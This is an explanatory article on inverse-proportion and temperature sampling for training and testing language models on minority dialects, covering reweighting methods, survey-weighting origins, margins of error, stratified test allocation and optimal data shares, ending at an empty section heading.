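# Oversampling underserved groups in inverse proportion to their size: what reweighting research predicts for language models and minority dialects

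## What is inverse-proportion sampling?

Inverse-proportion sampling is a method for training or testing a machine-learning model on data in which some groups of people supply many examples and others few. Each example gets a weight, or a chance of selection, inversely proportional to the size of its group. If one group is a tenth the size of another, each of its examples counts ten times as much. Engineers use the method mainly to correct unequal performance, since models tend to work less well for groups that supplied little of their training data.

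A language model might be trained on 1,000 texts, 950 in the standard variety of a language and 50 in a dialect. The standard variety is the form that schools and institutions favour, such as Standard American English (SAE). The model's loss on a text measures how wrong it is on that text. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over all 1,000 texts. The standard texts carry 95% of the weight in that average, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on every standard text by 0.01 counts as an improvement even if it raises the loss on every dialect text by 0.18.

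Inverse-proportion weighting gives each text a weight of 1/$n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of texts in its group. The standard texts have a total weight of 950 × 1/950 = 1, and the dialect texts have a total weight of 50 × 1/50 = 1, so the two groups have equal influence. Each dialect text counts 19 times as much as a standard one. The adjustment above now looks bad, because it harms the dialect 18 times as much as it helps the standard variety. The same weights also work as a sampling rule, called balanced sampling, in which a coin toss chooses the group and a text is then picked from that group at random. In 1,000 draws, each dialect text comes up ten times on average, and each standard text about 0.53 times.

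### Shares of the data and shares of the users

Here, a group is a part of the user population for which a model's performance is measured separately, such as the speakers of one dialect. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a group's prevalence, γ, which is its share of the population that the model will serve, from its allocation, α, which is its share of the dataset. The dialect in the example has an allocation of 0.05, but that doesn't determine its prevalence. If one user in five speaks it, γ is 0.2.

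Prevalence determines how much a group matters to the overall figure. Writing $R_g$ for the risk of group g, meaning its expected loss, the overall risk is

$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

Suppose the model errs on 5% of standard texts and 25% of dialect texts. The same model's overall error is 6% if γ = 0.05 for the dialect and 9% if γ = 0.2. You can't tell from either figure that the error rate is five times higher for one group than the other, which is why much of the research reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. Here it is 75%, whatever the prevalence. However, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) examines benchmarks in which a "group" is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs, not a user population in the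 sense above.

The two shares can also be used to correct the imbalance. Rolf and colleagues describe importance weights of γ/α, which make the training average an unbiased estimate of the risk in the real population. For a dialect with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the weight is 4, against 0.84 for the standard variety, so a dialect text counts 4.75 times as much as a standard one. Weights of 1/$n_g$ would make it count 19 times as much, which is the right importance weighting only if half the users speak the dialect. Using those weights for a smaller group gives its speakers more weight than their share of users, which may be a good decision about whom to serve but is not a statistical correction.

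### Four operations that change a group's influence

Papers use "reweighting" and "rebalancing" loosely for several methods. The table shows four of them applied to the 950 and the 50, over one pass through the data.

| Operation | Different standard texts | Different dialect texts | How the groups become equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | 950 | 50 | Each dialect text appears 19 times |
| Upweighting | 950 | 50 | Each dialect text appears once, with its loss multiplied by 19 |
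| Subsampling | 50 | 50 | The engineer discards 900 standard texts |
| Fresh data | 950 | 950 | Someone collects 900 new dialect texts |

Oversampling and upweighting are nearly equivalent in theory. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that any sampling scheme of this kind has a set of loss weights that gives the same overall objective. The choice would make no difference if each training step used the whole dataset, but in practice each step uses a small random batch. If batches of ten texts are drawn from the 1,000 without oversampling, about 60% of them contain no dialect. Under upweighting, a dialect text then appears only occasionally and affects the model 19 times as strongly as the other texts in its batch. Under oversampling, an average batch has five dialect texts with ordinary weight. The average effect is the same, but it varies less from batch to batch.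 When Li and colleagues trained a translation model on a large Czech dataset and a small Romanian one, the variance in the size of the training signal between batches was 2.25 under upweighting and 0.62 under oversampling.

A method's name doesn't reliably show which of the two a study used. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" groups to mean changing the probability of drawing each example, which is oversampling in the terms used here.

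Subsampling instead equalizes the groups by cutting the large one down to the size of the small one. This discards nine-tenths of the data in the example, but Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first, partly because it is faster and less sensitive to training settings. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) points out that subsampling requires knowing which group each text belongs to. Oversampling and upweighting by group have the same limit.

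Only new data adds information about the dialect. Fifty texts repeated 19 times have the same accidents of topic, author and spelling as the original fifty. For an estimate of the model's average loss on the dialect, 950 independent texts would cut the standard error by a factor of √19, about 4.4, while repetition leaves it unchanged. Rolf and colleagues describe how, after the *Gender Shades* study exposed the errors of commercial facial recognition on certain groups, companies collected more data from those groups and often raised their aggregate accuracy in the process. They also warn that targeted collection can place a burden of surveillance on the people it is meant to help, or bypass their consent. Part of the appeal of repeating old examples is that it avoids these harms.

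### Temperature sampling

Between leaving the data as they come and balancing them completely lies a continuous scale. Temperature sampling draws from group g with probability

$$p_g = \frac{n_g^{1/\tau}}{\sum_h n_h^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all groups and τ, the temperature, sets the strength of the correction. At τ = 1 the sampling is proportional to size. As τ grows, every exponent approaches zero, every group's term approaches one, and the sampling becomes balanced. With two groups of 950 and 50 the scale looks like this:

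| τ | Dialect share of draws | Weight of one dialect text relative to one standard text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 4.4 |
| 3.33 | 29% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 36% | 10.5 |
| very large | 50% | 19 |

The formula is common in multilingual training, where the groups are languages. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) compared proportional sampling with equal sampling on 25 billion sentence pairs, and found that equal sampling helped languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. Most developers have since chosen temperatures between these two extremes. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists temperatures of 1.43 for the multilingual model mBERT, 2 for XLM, and 3.33 for both XLM-R and mT5. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reports a much weaker correction for a mixture of eleven languages, with a temperature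 of 1.21 that reduced English from 94.3% of the text to 89.7%.

"Size" needs a unit, and the choice matters more than it may seem. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) counts words. Chung and colleagues count characters, because some languages do not put spaces between words and because counting tokens (the word fragments a model processes) requires a tokenizer already built from some mixture of languages.

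Speech researchers have applied the same idea to dialects. Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, trained a speech recogniser on Mandarin and 22 Chinese dialects. They rejected proportional sampling because small dialects would rarely appear in training, and equal sampling because the model might overfit the smallest datasets, learning their particular recordings instead of the dialect. Using a setting between the two, they report a 38% improvement in dialect recognition accuracy over their previous system and a loss of about 0.2% on standard Mandarin. They also redesigned the tokenizer, so the improvement can't all be attributed to sampling.

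### From surveys to fairness

The arithmetic comes from survey statistics. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, trace the modern theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who showed the benefits of dividing a population into strata and sampling each at random. Until then, the popular practice was to build a sample with the same makeup as the population. When strata are sampled at different rates, a plain average over the sample is biased. Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943, and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, corrected this bias by weighting each unit by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain this weight as the number of people in the population whom one respondent represents.

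Survey weights and training weights can have opposite effects on a minority group. A pollster who interviews 500 of 950,000 standard speakers and 500 of 50,000 dialect speakers gives each standard speaker a weight of 1,900 and each dialect speaker a weight of 100. These weights reduce the oversampled dialect group to its true share of the population. In training, weighting examples by 1/$n_g$ gives a minority more weight than its share of the data.

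*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces how the idea reached machine learning through physics-style simulation and the problem of distribution shift. Importance sampling, which the survey dates to Kahn and Harris in 1951, estimates an average over one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. In 2000, Shimodaira applied such ratios to training under covariate shift, where the inputs differ between training and use but the right answer to any given input stays the same. The full ratio was unstable in experiments, and Shimodaira also proposed softening it by raising it to a power λ between 0 and 1. When the distributions are over groups and the target gives every group an equal share, this is equivalent to temperature sampling with λ = 1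 − 1/τ.

Later work addressed changes in the shares of subpopulations rather than changes in inputs, and many studies weighted each example by the inverse of its subpopulation's frequency. Fairness researchers also aimed to equalise performance between groups or to make it as good as possible for the worst-off group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), one method for the second aim, trains to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the group weights change during training. Kimura and Hino wrote in 2024 that the behaviour of importance weighting in large language models was not yet understood.

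Another fairness technique is also called "reweighting". Kamiran and Calders' weights keep each group's total weight the same but make the rate of positive outcomes (loan approvals, say) equal across groups in the weighted data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) shows that this can affect a small group's predictions more than a large group's. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights shift each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is close to the large group's own rate. Predictions for the group with the higher rate of positive outcomes shifted by −0.26 on the log-odds scale when it was the minority, and by −0.07 when it was the majority.

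### Small groups and underserved groups

A dialect is a form of a language that belongs to a region or social group, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The standard variety is also a dialect. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) explain that the support of governments and schools sets it apart. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) lacks that support. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that models as recent as GPT-5.5 reason less accurately on questions in AAVE than on the same questions in Standard American English (SAE).

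A group is underserved if the model makes more errors for it, and small if it has few examples. Inverse-proportion weights depend only on size. Suppose the example also included a second dialect with 50 texts that differs from the standard variety in a handful of spellings. The model may already handle this dialect well, because nearly everything it learns from the 950 standard texts carries over, but the dialect's texts would still get the 19-fold weight.

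Kantharuban and colleagues studied translation systems across 30 dialects of seven languages. The number of people who speak a dialect had almost no correlation with how well the systems translated into it (0.04) or out of it (−0.13). Translation quality correlated more strongly with how similar the dialect's vocabulary was to that of the best-served variety (0.48 into the dialect and 0.69 out of it). The study counted speakers rather than training texts, so it doesn't show how much the number of texts matters, but it does show that a group's population is a poor guide to its error. Some methods therefore test group size and error separately. *Mining the Minoria* (2024) looks for groups that are much smaller than the dataset and whose loss exceeds the average by a set margin, and *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) identifies the worst-off group by its test accuracy alone.

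### Training and evaluation

Inverse-proportion sampling changes the model when used in training, but it can also be used to build a test set, where it changes only what the tester measures. For example, a tester might draw 500 standard and 500 dialect texts, where a proportional draw would give 950 and 50. The estimate for the dialect then uses ten times as many texts, provided they are new and not the same 50 repeated.

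However, a plain average over the balanced test no longer measures accuracy across the user population. The model with 95% accuracy on standard texts and 75% on dialect texts averages 85% on the balanced test. If dialect speakers are 5% of its users, its overall accuracy is 94%. To get that figure, the tester has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of users.

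## How should a test set be sampled to measure a small group?

A random sample of 1,000 user questions can measure a model's overall accuracy well, but if 5% of users speak a dialect, only about 50 of the questions will be in it, too few to show much about the model's accuracy on that dialect. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing from each group separately, which lets the tester choose how many questions to take from each. The best numbers depend on whether the tester wants to measure overall accuracy, accuracy on the dialect, or the gap between the dialect and the standard variety.

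### The margin of error

Fifty questions are too few because of the standard error, the typical distance between the accuracy on a sample and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, which few developers did at the time.

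Suppose the model's accuracy is 70% on dialect questions and 80% on the rest. With 50 dialect questions, the interval for the dialect is ±12.7 points, so the tester can't tell whether the model does much worse on the dialect or equally well. With 500 dialect questions and 500 others, the interval narrows to ±4.0 points. Even an interval of ±5 points requires about 323 dialect questions, and a proportional sample would need about 6,450 questions in total to include that many.

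The simple formula is also slightly too optimistic for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small test sets and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model answers every question correctly, because the interval then has no width. They recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for this, or a simple Bayesian one. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

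The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in many multilingual and dialect benchmarks they aren't. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, which are versions of 250 problems in several languages. When Miller treated the versions of each problem as a cluster, the standard error of the overall score was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when every question counted as independent. A benchmark that puts each of 400 questions into ten dialects also violates the assumption if its makers report one score over all 4,000 versions.

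Asking the model each question several times averages out randomness in its answers but does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, six answers per question cut the variance of the average score by five-ninths, and unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions, much as adding information in training requires fresh data.

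Someone who wants to know how well a model serves a dialect's speakers needs to estimate its accuracy on all similar questions, beyond the 50 in the test. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls this generalized accuracy. It has wider error bars than benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions and has no sampling error if testers have measured those questions exactly.

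### Weighting scores back to prevalence

In the balanced test set, the model correctly answers 350 of 500 dialect questions and 400 of 500 others, so its overall score is 75%. Weighting each group's accuracy by its prevalence gives the true overall accuracy, 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 80% = 79.5%.

Horvitz and Thompson's survey weights give the same result. Suppose the tester drew the 1,000 questions from a pool of 100,000, of which 5,000 were in the dialect. Each dialect question had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 10. Each of the others had a 1 in 190 chance, so it gets a weight of 190. The weighted correct answers add up to 350 × 10 + 400 × 190 = 79,500, or 79.5% of the pool.

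The variance of the weighted score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sum_g \frac{\gamma_g^2 s_g^2}{n_g}$$

where $s_g$ is the standard deviation of scores in group g, equal to $\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$ when answers are right or wrong, and $n_g$ is the number of test questions from the group. (The formula ignores a small correction for samples that use up much of the pool.) For the proportional test set the overall interval is ±2.5 points, and for the balanced one it is ±3.3. The standard variety supplies 95% of the weight in both cases, but only half of the balanced test's questions.

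An error in the assumed prevalence has a limited effect here. If 10% of users speak the dialect rather than 5%, the true overall score is 79.0%, half a point below the estimate. The result also depends on correct group labels. A biased selection of questions within a group can be much worse, because more data doesn't fix it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this using conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A developer who builds a dialect test from user complaints would have the same problem, however many complaints there were.

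Kawano and colleagues recommend that disaggregated evaluations, which report each group's score separately, give every item a known, nonzero chance of selection. In work on Québec French, aggregate scores hid losses.

### Which allocation suits which aim

For the overall score, the variance above is smallest under Neyman allocation, which sets $n_g$ proportional to $\gamma_g s_g$ and so takes more questions from groups that are large or have variable scores. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains that adding one question to a group that already has $n_g$ reduces the variance by $\gamma_g^2 s_g^2 / [n_g(n_g+1)]$, so a tester who always adds the next question to the group with the largest reduction ends up with the best allocation.

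The best sample sizes for measuring the gap between two groups don't depend on the groups' prevalence. The variance of the gap is $s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2$, which, for a fixed total number of questions, is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $s_g$. In the test set sampled in proportion to prevalence, one more dialect question would reduce this variance about 465 times as much as one more standard question. Measuring both groups equally precisely requires $s_g^2/n_g$ to be the same for each, so $n_g$ must be proportional to $s_g^2$.

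| Allocation of 1,000 questions | Dialect questions | Dialect interval | Gap interval | Weighted overall interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | ±12.7 | ±13.0 | ±2.5 |
| Best for the overall score (Neyman) | 57 | ±11.9 | ±12.2 | ±2.5 |
| One quarter dialect | 250 | ±5.7 | ±6.4 | ±2.7 |
| Equal | 500 | ±4.0 | ±5.3 | ±3.3 |
| Best for the gap | 534 | ±3.9 | ±5.3 | ±3.5 |
| Equal precision | 568 | ±3.8 | ±5.3 | ±3.6 |

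Neyman allocation adds only seven dialect questions to the proportional sample, so a test set that is optimal for the overall score measures the dialect score very imprecisely. Equal sampling is close to the best choice for measuring the gap. If the tester cares about both, taking a quarter of the questions from the dialect is a good compromise, because it more than halves the dialect's interval and widens the overall one by about 0.2 points.

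The standard deviations make little difference in this example because they are similar, 0.46 for the dialect and 0.40 for the rest. They matter more for stronger models. If a model scored 90% on the dialect and 97% on the rest, they would be 0.30 and 0.17, and equal precision would require about three-quarters of the questions to be in the dialect. Morikawa and colleagues show that when questions differ in price, the best number from each group is divided by the square root of the price per question. If a dialect question costs four times as much to write and check as a standard one, the tester should buy half as many dialect questions for each standard question as the table suggests.

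Testers don't know the standard deviations in advance, and estimating them from a small pilot is risky. A model with 90% accuracy has a 35% chance of answering all ten pilot questions correctly. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that relies on it will take no more questions from that group. In Morikawa and colleagues' experiments, rules of this type sometimes had errors more than ten times as large as the best allocation's. Their own method, which allows for uncertainty about the standard deviations, reduced the squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation on a set of online comments. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) found that Neyman allocation based on an image model's own confidence could do worse than plain random sampling when that confidence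 was poorly calibrated. For a test of two or three dialects, equal allocation is simpler and nearly as accurate.

With dozens of groups, there may be too few questions to measure each group well, however they are allocated. Kawano and colleagues studied a benchmark with 34 task types and about 27 graded answers per type. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points. They reduced this to 5.9 by using earlier models' results on the same questions and by pulling each noisy estimate towards a value predicted from related groups. The pull is strongest for the groups with the least data, so if a model handles a small dialect unusually badly, the estimate could understate the problem.

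### Asking the same question in two varieties

The calculations so far assume that the dialect and standard questions are unrelated. Many dialect benchmarks instead ask the model each question twice, once in each variety. Some questions are hard in any wording, and comparing the two answers question by question removes that source of noise. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference between the two average scores by twice the covariance between the scores, divided by the number of questions.

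Suppose the tester has 500 questions, each written in both varieties, and the model again scores 80% and 70%. It might answer 330 correctly in both varieties, 70 only in the standard variety, 20 only in the dialect, and 80 in neither. The interval for the ten-point gap is then ±3.6 points, compared with ±5.3 for 500 unrelated questions per variety.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. If b is the number that the model gets right only in the standard variety and c the number it gets right only in the dialect, the usual statistic, as given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

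$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

In the example, the statistic is 49²/90 = 26.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When few pairs differ, an exact version of the test treats each differing pair as a fair coin toss and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version to compare language models on Yiddish. With only 50 questions in the same proportions, the split would be 7 to 2, and fair tosses would produce one at least that uneven 18% of the time. Pairing makes better use of a small sample, but 50 questions are still too few to establish a ten-point gap.

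Small test sets are a practical problem for small languages. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) reports tests in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, a mixed urban variety, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each comparison has 114 test items. In one comparison, a model that saw both sentences got 43 right and a model that saw only the second got 53. The difference was almost nine percentage points, but the p-value was 0.21.

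In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested models on ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 reasoning questions, each written in both Standard English and AAVE. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.2% on the Standard English versions and 86.6% on the AAVE ones. An unpaired comparison would have had a margin of error of ±2.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Under McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, the gap was significant even after a correction for testing many models.

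A paired gap still depends on which questions the benchmark includes. GPT-4o's score on ReDial fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of the lost answers came from one set of 240 planning questions, where accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. When the model was told to reason step by step, it lost only ten points on those questions. The average loss of 11.6 points therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy an AAVE speaker would lose on any particular kind of task.

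Paired tests also leave out differences in what people ask. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, whatever the dialect. If 60% of dialect speakers' questions are hard and 40% of standard speakers' are, the model will score 72% for dialect speakers and 78% for standard speakers. Weighting one group's questions to match the other's mix, as the paper suggests, would remove this gap. A paired test also removes it, because both groups get the same questions. But dialect speakers still get more wrong answers in practice, so a developer who wants to know how well the model serves them also needs a sample of their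 own questions.

### Who should write the dialect questions?

Testers can generate thousands of dialect questions automatically by applying grammatical rules to standard English ones. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) does this with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English according to documented features of other varieties. The three benchmarks it converts have between 9,427 and 14,042 questions, enough for a margin of error of less than one point. That margin covers only sampling error, so adding more questions won't help if the rewritten ones differ from how speakers write.

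The evidence suggests that generating dialect by rule often makes it too mild. Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAVE features to Standard English questions, and performance fell less than it did on versions written by AAVE speakers. Yang used a model to score how similar pairs of texts were in meaning. Rule-generated dialect scored above 0.98 against the Standard English original, while AAVE tweets scored 0.92 against human rewrites in Standard English. The comparison is only suggestive because the kinds of text differ, but it is consistent with rules leaving most of a sentence unchanged.

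Rules can also produce dialect that nobody uses. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native speakers, linguists where possible, to rate the features in eWAVE, the atlas of English grammar behind many of these programs. Their ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of features. The paper also found that text made directly from the atlas's rules was exaggerated and often antiquated; one earlier system had an Irish speaker use "thou" when asking for advice. The atlas covers only grammar, so the rules miss vocabulary and spelling. A test made this way could make the dialect look harder or easier for the model than it is, and the error bars won't show which.

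Language models can translate questions into a dialect more flexibly, but they don't always follow its grammar or spelling. Oh and colleagues found that even strong models reverted to standard American grammar despite instructions not to, and used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American ones. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects, then had another model translate them back. The meaning and toxicity barely changed. Back-translation is a useful check on meaning, but it can't show that a speaker would have written the prompt that way. The study also kept only prompts that GPT-5.4 had successfully translated into all five dialects. Since GPT-5.4 refused some harmful prompts, the test may underrepresent the kinds it was most likely to refuse.

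Scores become especially unreliable when the same resource produces the training data and the test. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained models on synthetic Korean dialect and measured how much of the benefit of real data they recovered. One measure counted dialect words from a fixed list. On that measure, the model recovered 91.8% of the benefit when the program that generated the training examples could use the listed words, and 8.1% when it couldn't. Three measures that didn't use the list hardly changed, so the first model had mostly learned the listed words without becoming much better at the dialect.

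Some recent benchmarks rely on speakers instead. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrote the questions, and two reviewers checked the results. For *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026), native speakers corrected machine-translated questions. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who build dialect resources, allows synthetic text only as a labelled supplement to human text. Relying on speakers makes tests smaller. The table gives the margin of error for one dialect in several benchmarks, assuming 70% accuracy and independent questions.

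| Source | Questions per dialect | Who or what produced the dialect wording | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 200 | Speakers, in recorded conversations | ±6.4 |
| Yang | About 300 | Speakers (adapted from ReDial) | ±5.2 |
| *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* | 400 | Machine translation that speakers corrected | ±4.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,216 | Speakers | ±2.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4,616 | Machine translation | ±1.3 |
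| *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* | 9,427 to 14,042 | Grammatical rules | ±0.8 to ±0.9 |

Even the larger benchmarks written by speakers become small when divided by task. ReDial, for example, takes only 150 to 240 questions from each of its seven sources. But a few hundred questions written by speakers usually measure accuracy better than ten thousand generated by rules. With 300 questions, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 2.6 points, so a rule-generated test that is off by five points is worse no matter how many questions it has.

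A tester can also combine the two kinds. Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Kawano and colleagues build on, starts with an easily obtained prediction for every item and corrects it with a smaller sample of trustworthy results. Rule-made questions could supply the predictions. Suppose a model scores 77% on 10,000 of them, and speakers rewrite a random 300. If the model scores 77% on the rule-made versions of those 300 and 70% on the speakers' versions, the tester subtracts seven points from the full result, which gives an estimate of 70%. If the model gets one version right and the other wrong on 39 of the 300 questions, the margin is about ±4 points, against ±5.2 from the 300 alone. Poor predictions can make the estimate less accurate. In Kawano and colleagues' benchmark, a weak predictor raised the typical error from 8.2 points to 10.6, and they avoided this by estimating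 from the data how much of the correction to apply.

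## Does a larger minority share lower overall accuracy?

In a training set of fixed size, raising a small group's share above its share of the user population usually improves overall accuracy up to a point, then lowers it. That point depends mostly on how fast a group's error falls as it gets more examples. Rolf and colleagues proposed a simple model of this that can be used to calculate the best share.

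### A model of group risk

In the model, the risk of group g is approximately

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p} + \kappa_g^2 n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. (Rolf and colleagues write $\tau_g$ for $\kappa_g$, but here τ always means the temperature.)

The σ term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. For a dialect, it might come from vocabulary and grammar that the standard variety lacks. The exponent p sets how fast this error shrinks. Doubling the group's examples cuts the term by 50% if p = 1, 29% if p = 0.5 and 7% if p = 0.1. The κ term is error that examples from any group can reduce, such as errors on words that all varieties share. The constant δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

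If a developer trains a separate model for each group, no group benefits from another's data, so κ is zero. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters to the task, σ is zero and every mix of groups is equally good. Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. With noise of variance $s^2$ and d shared features, a group's expected squared error is about

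$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

Estimating the group's intercept requires the group's own examples, which accounts for the $1/n_g$ term, but the model can learn the slopes from everyone's examples. With 50 features and 1,000 examples, 100 of them from the minority, the minority's own term is 0.01 and the shared term is 0.05. In this case, doubling the whole dataset in its existing proportions would help the minority more than doubling only its own examples.

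The model builds on *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which fitted a similar curve, without the shared term, to each group.

### The best share for overall risk

Once the total n is fixed, only the σ term depends on the mix of groups. Minimising overall risk then means minimising

$$\sum_g \gamma_g \sigma_g^2 (\alpha_g n)^{-p}$$

where γ is a group's share of users and α its share of the training set, as before. One more example from group g lowers this sum by about $p\,\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 n_g^{-(p+1)}$. At the best allocation, this amount must be the same for every group, since otherwise the developer could improve the result by swapping an example from one group for an example from another. Solving for α gives

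$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

If σ is the same for all groups, this is temperature sampling with τ = 1 + p, applied to the groups' shares of users. A temperature of 2 is therefore best when p = 1. The temperature of 3.33 that developers chose for XLM-R and mT5 would minimise overall risk only if p were 2.33, a very fast rate of learning. However, the formula assumes that every example is different, whereas temperature sampling often repeats examples, which generally helps less than adding new ones.

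Suppose 10% of users speak a dialect, the training set has 1,000 examples, and σ² = 1 for both groups. The table omits the other two terms, which don't depend on the mix.

| p | Allocation | Dialect share | Dialect risk | Standard risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proportional | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | Best for overall risk | 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | Balanced | 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
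| 0.5 | Proportional | 10% | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | Best for overall risk | 19% | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The best share exceeds 10% in both cases because the dialect has so few examples that each new one helps a lot. Starting from the proportional mix, adding one dialect example lowers overall risk nine times as much as adding one standard example if p = 1, and three times as much if p = 0.5, even though standard speakers outnumber dialect speakers nine to one.

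With p = 1, balancing the data leaves overall risk the same as under proportional sampling. The dialect's risk falls to a fifth of what it was, but standard speakers are worse off. With p = 0.5, balancing raises overall risk by 12%, though a smaller correction need not raise it. The dialect's share of the data can rise to about 31% before overall risk returns to 0.040, its level under proportional sampling, and by then the dialect's own risk has fallen from 0.100 to 0.056.

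The same comparison works for any number of groups. With G groups and σ² = 1, overall risk is

$$\frac{1}{n^p}\sum_g \gamma_g^{1-p} \ \text{ (proportional)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{G^p}{n^p} \ \text{ (balanced)}$$

At p = 1, both equal G/n, whatever the group sizes. When p is below 1, the proportional sum reaches its maximum, $G^p$, only if all groups are the same size. So when groups differ in size, full balance lowers overall accuracy compared with proportional sampling if p is below 1, and raises it if p is above 1.

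These results change if one group is harder to learn than another. With p = 1 and the same 10% of users, balanced data are best overall if the dialect's σ² is nine times that of the standard variety, and proportional data are best if it is one-ninth. For two groups, Rolf and colleagues proved that the best split gives the smaller group a larger share of the data than its share of users if its σ is at least as large as the other group's, and less than half of the data if its σ is no larger. With more than two groups and equal σ, even a fairly large minority can get more than its proportional share. If groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of users and p = 1, the best shares of the data are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

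The best allocation also depends on the price of an example from each group, as it does for test questions. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget who pays more for examples from some groups than from others. In Rolf and colleagues' model, the solution divides $\gamma_g\sigma_g^2$ by the price before taking the power. With p = 1, this is the same square-root rule as for test questions.

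A small group's best share of the training data for overall accuracy is larger than its best share of the test questions for measuring that accuracy. For the dialect, the best training share at p = 1 is 25%, while Neyman allocation with equal standard deviations would give it 10% of the test questions. The shares differ because a group's risk contributes to overall risk in proportion to γ, while its sampling error contributes to the variance of the overall score in proportion to γ².

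### Experiments on five datasets

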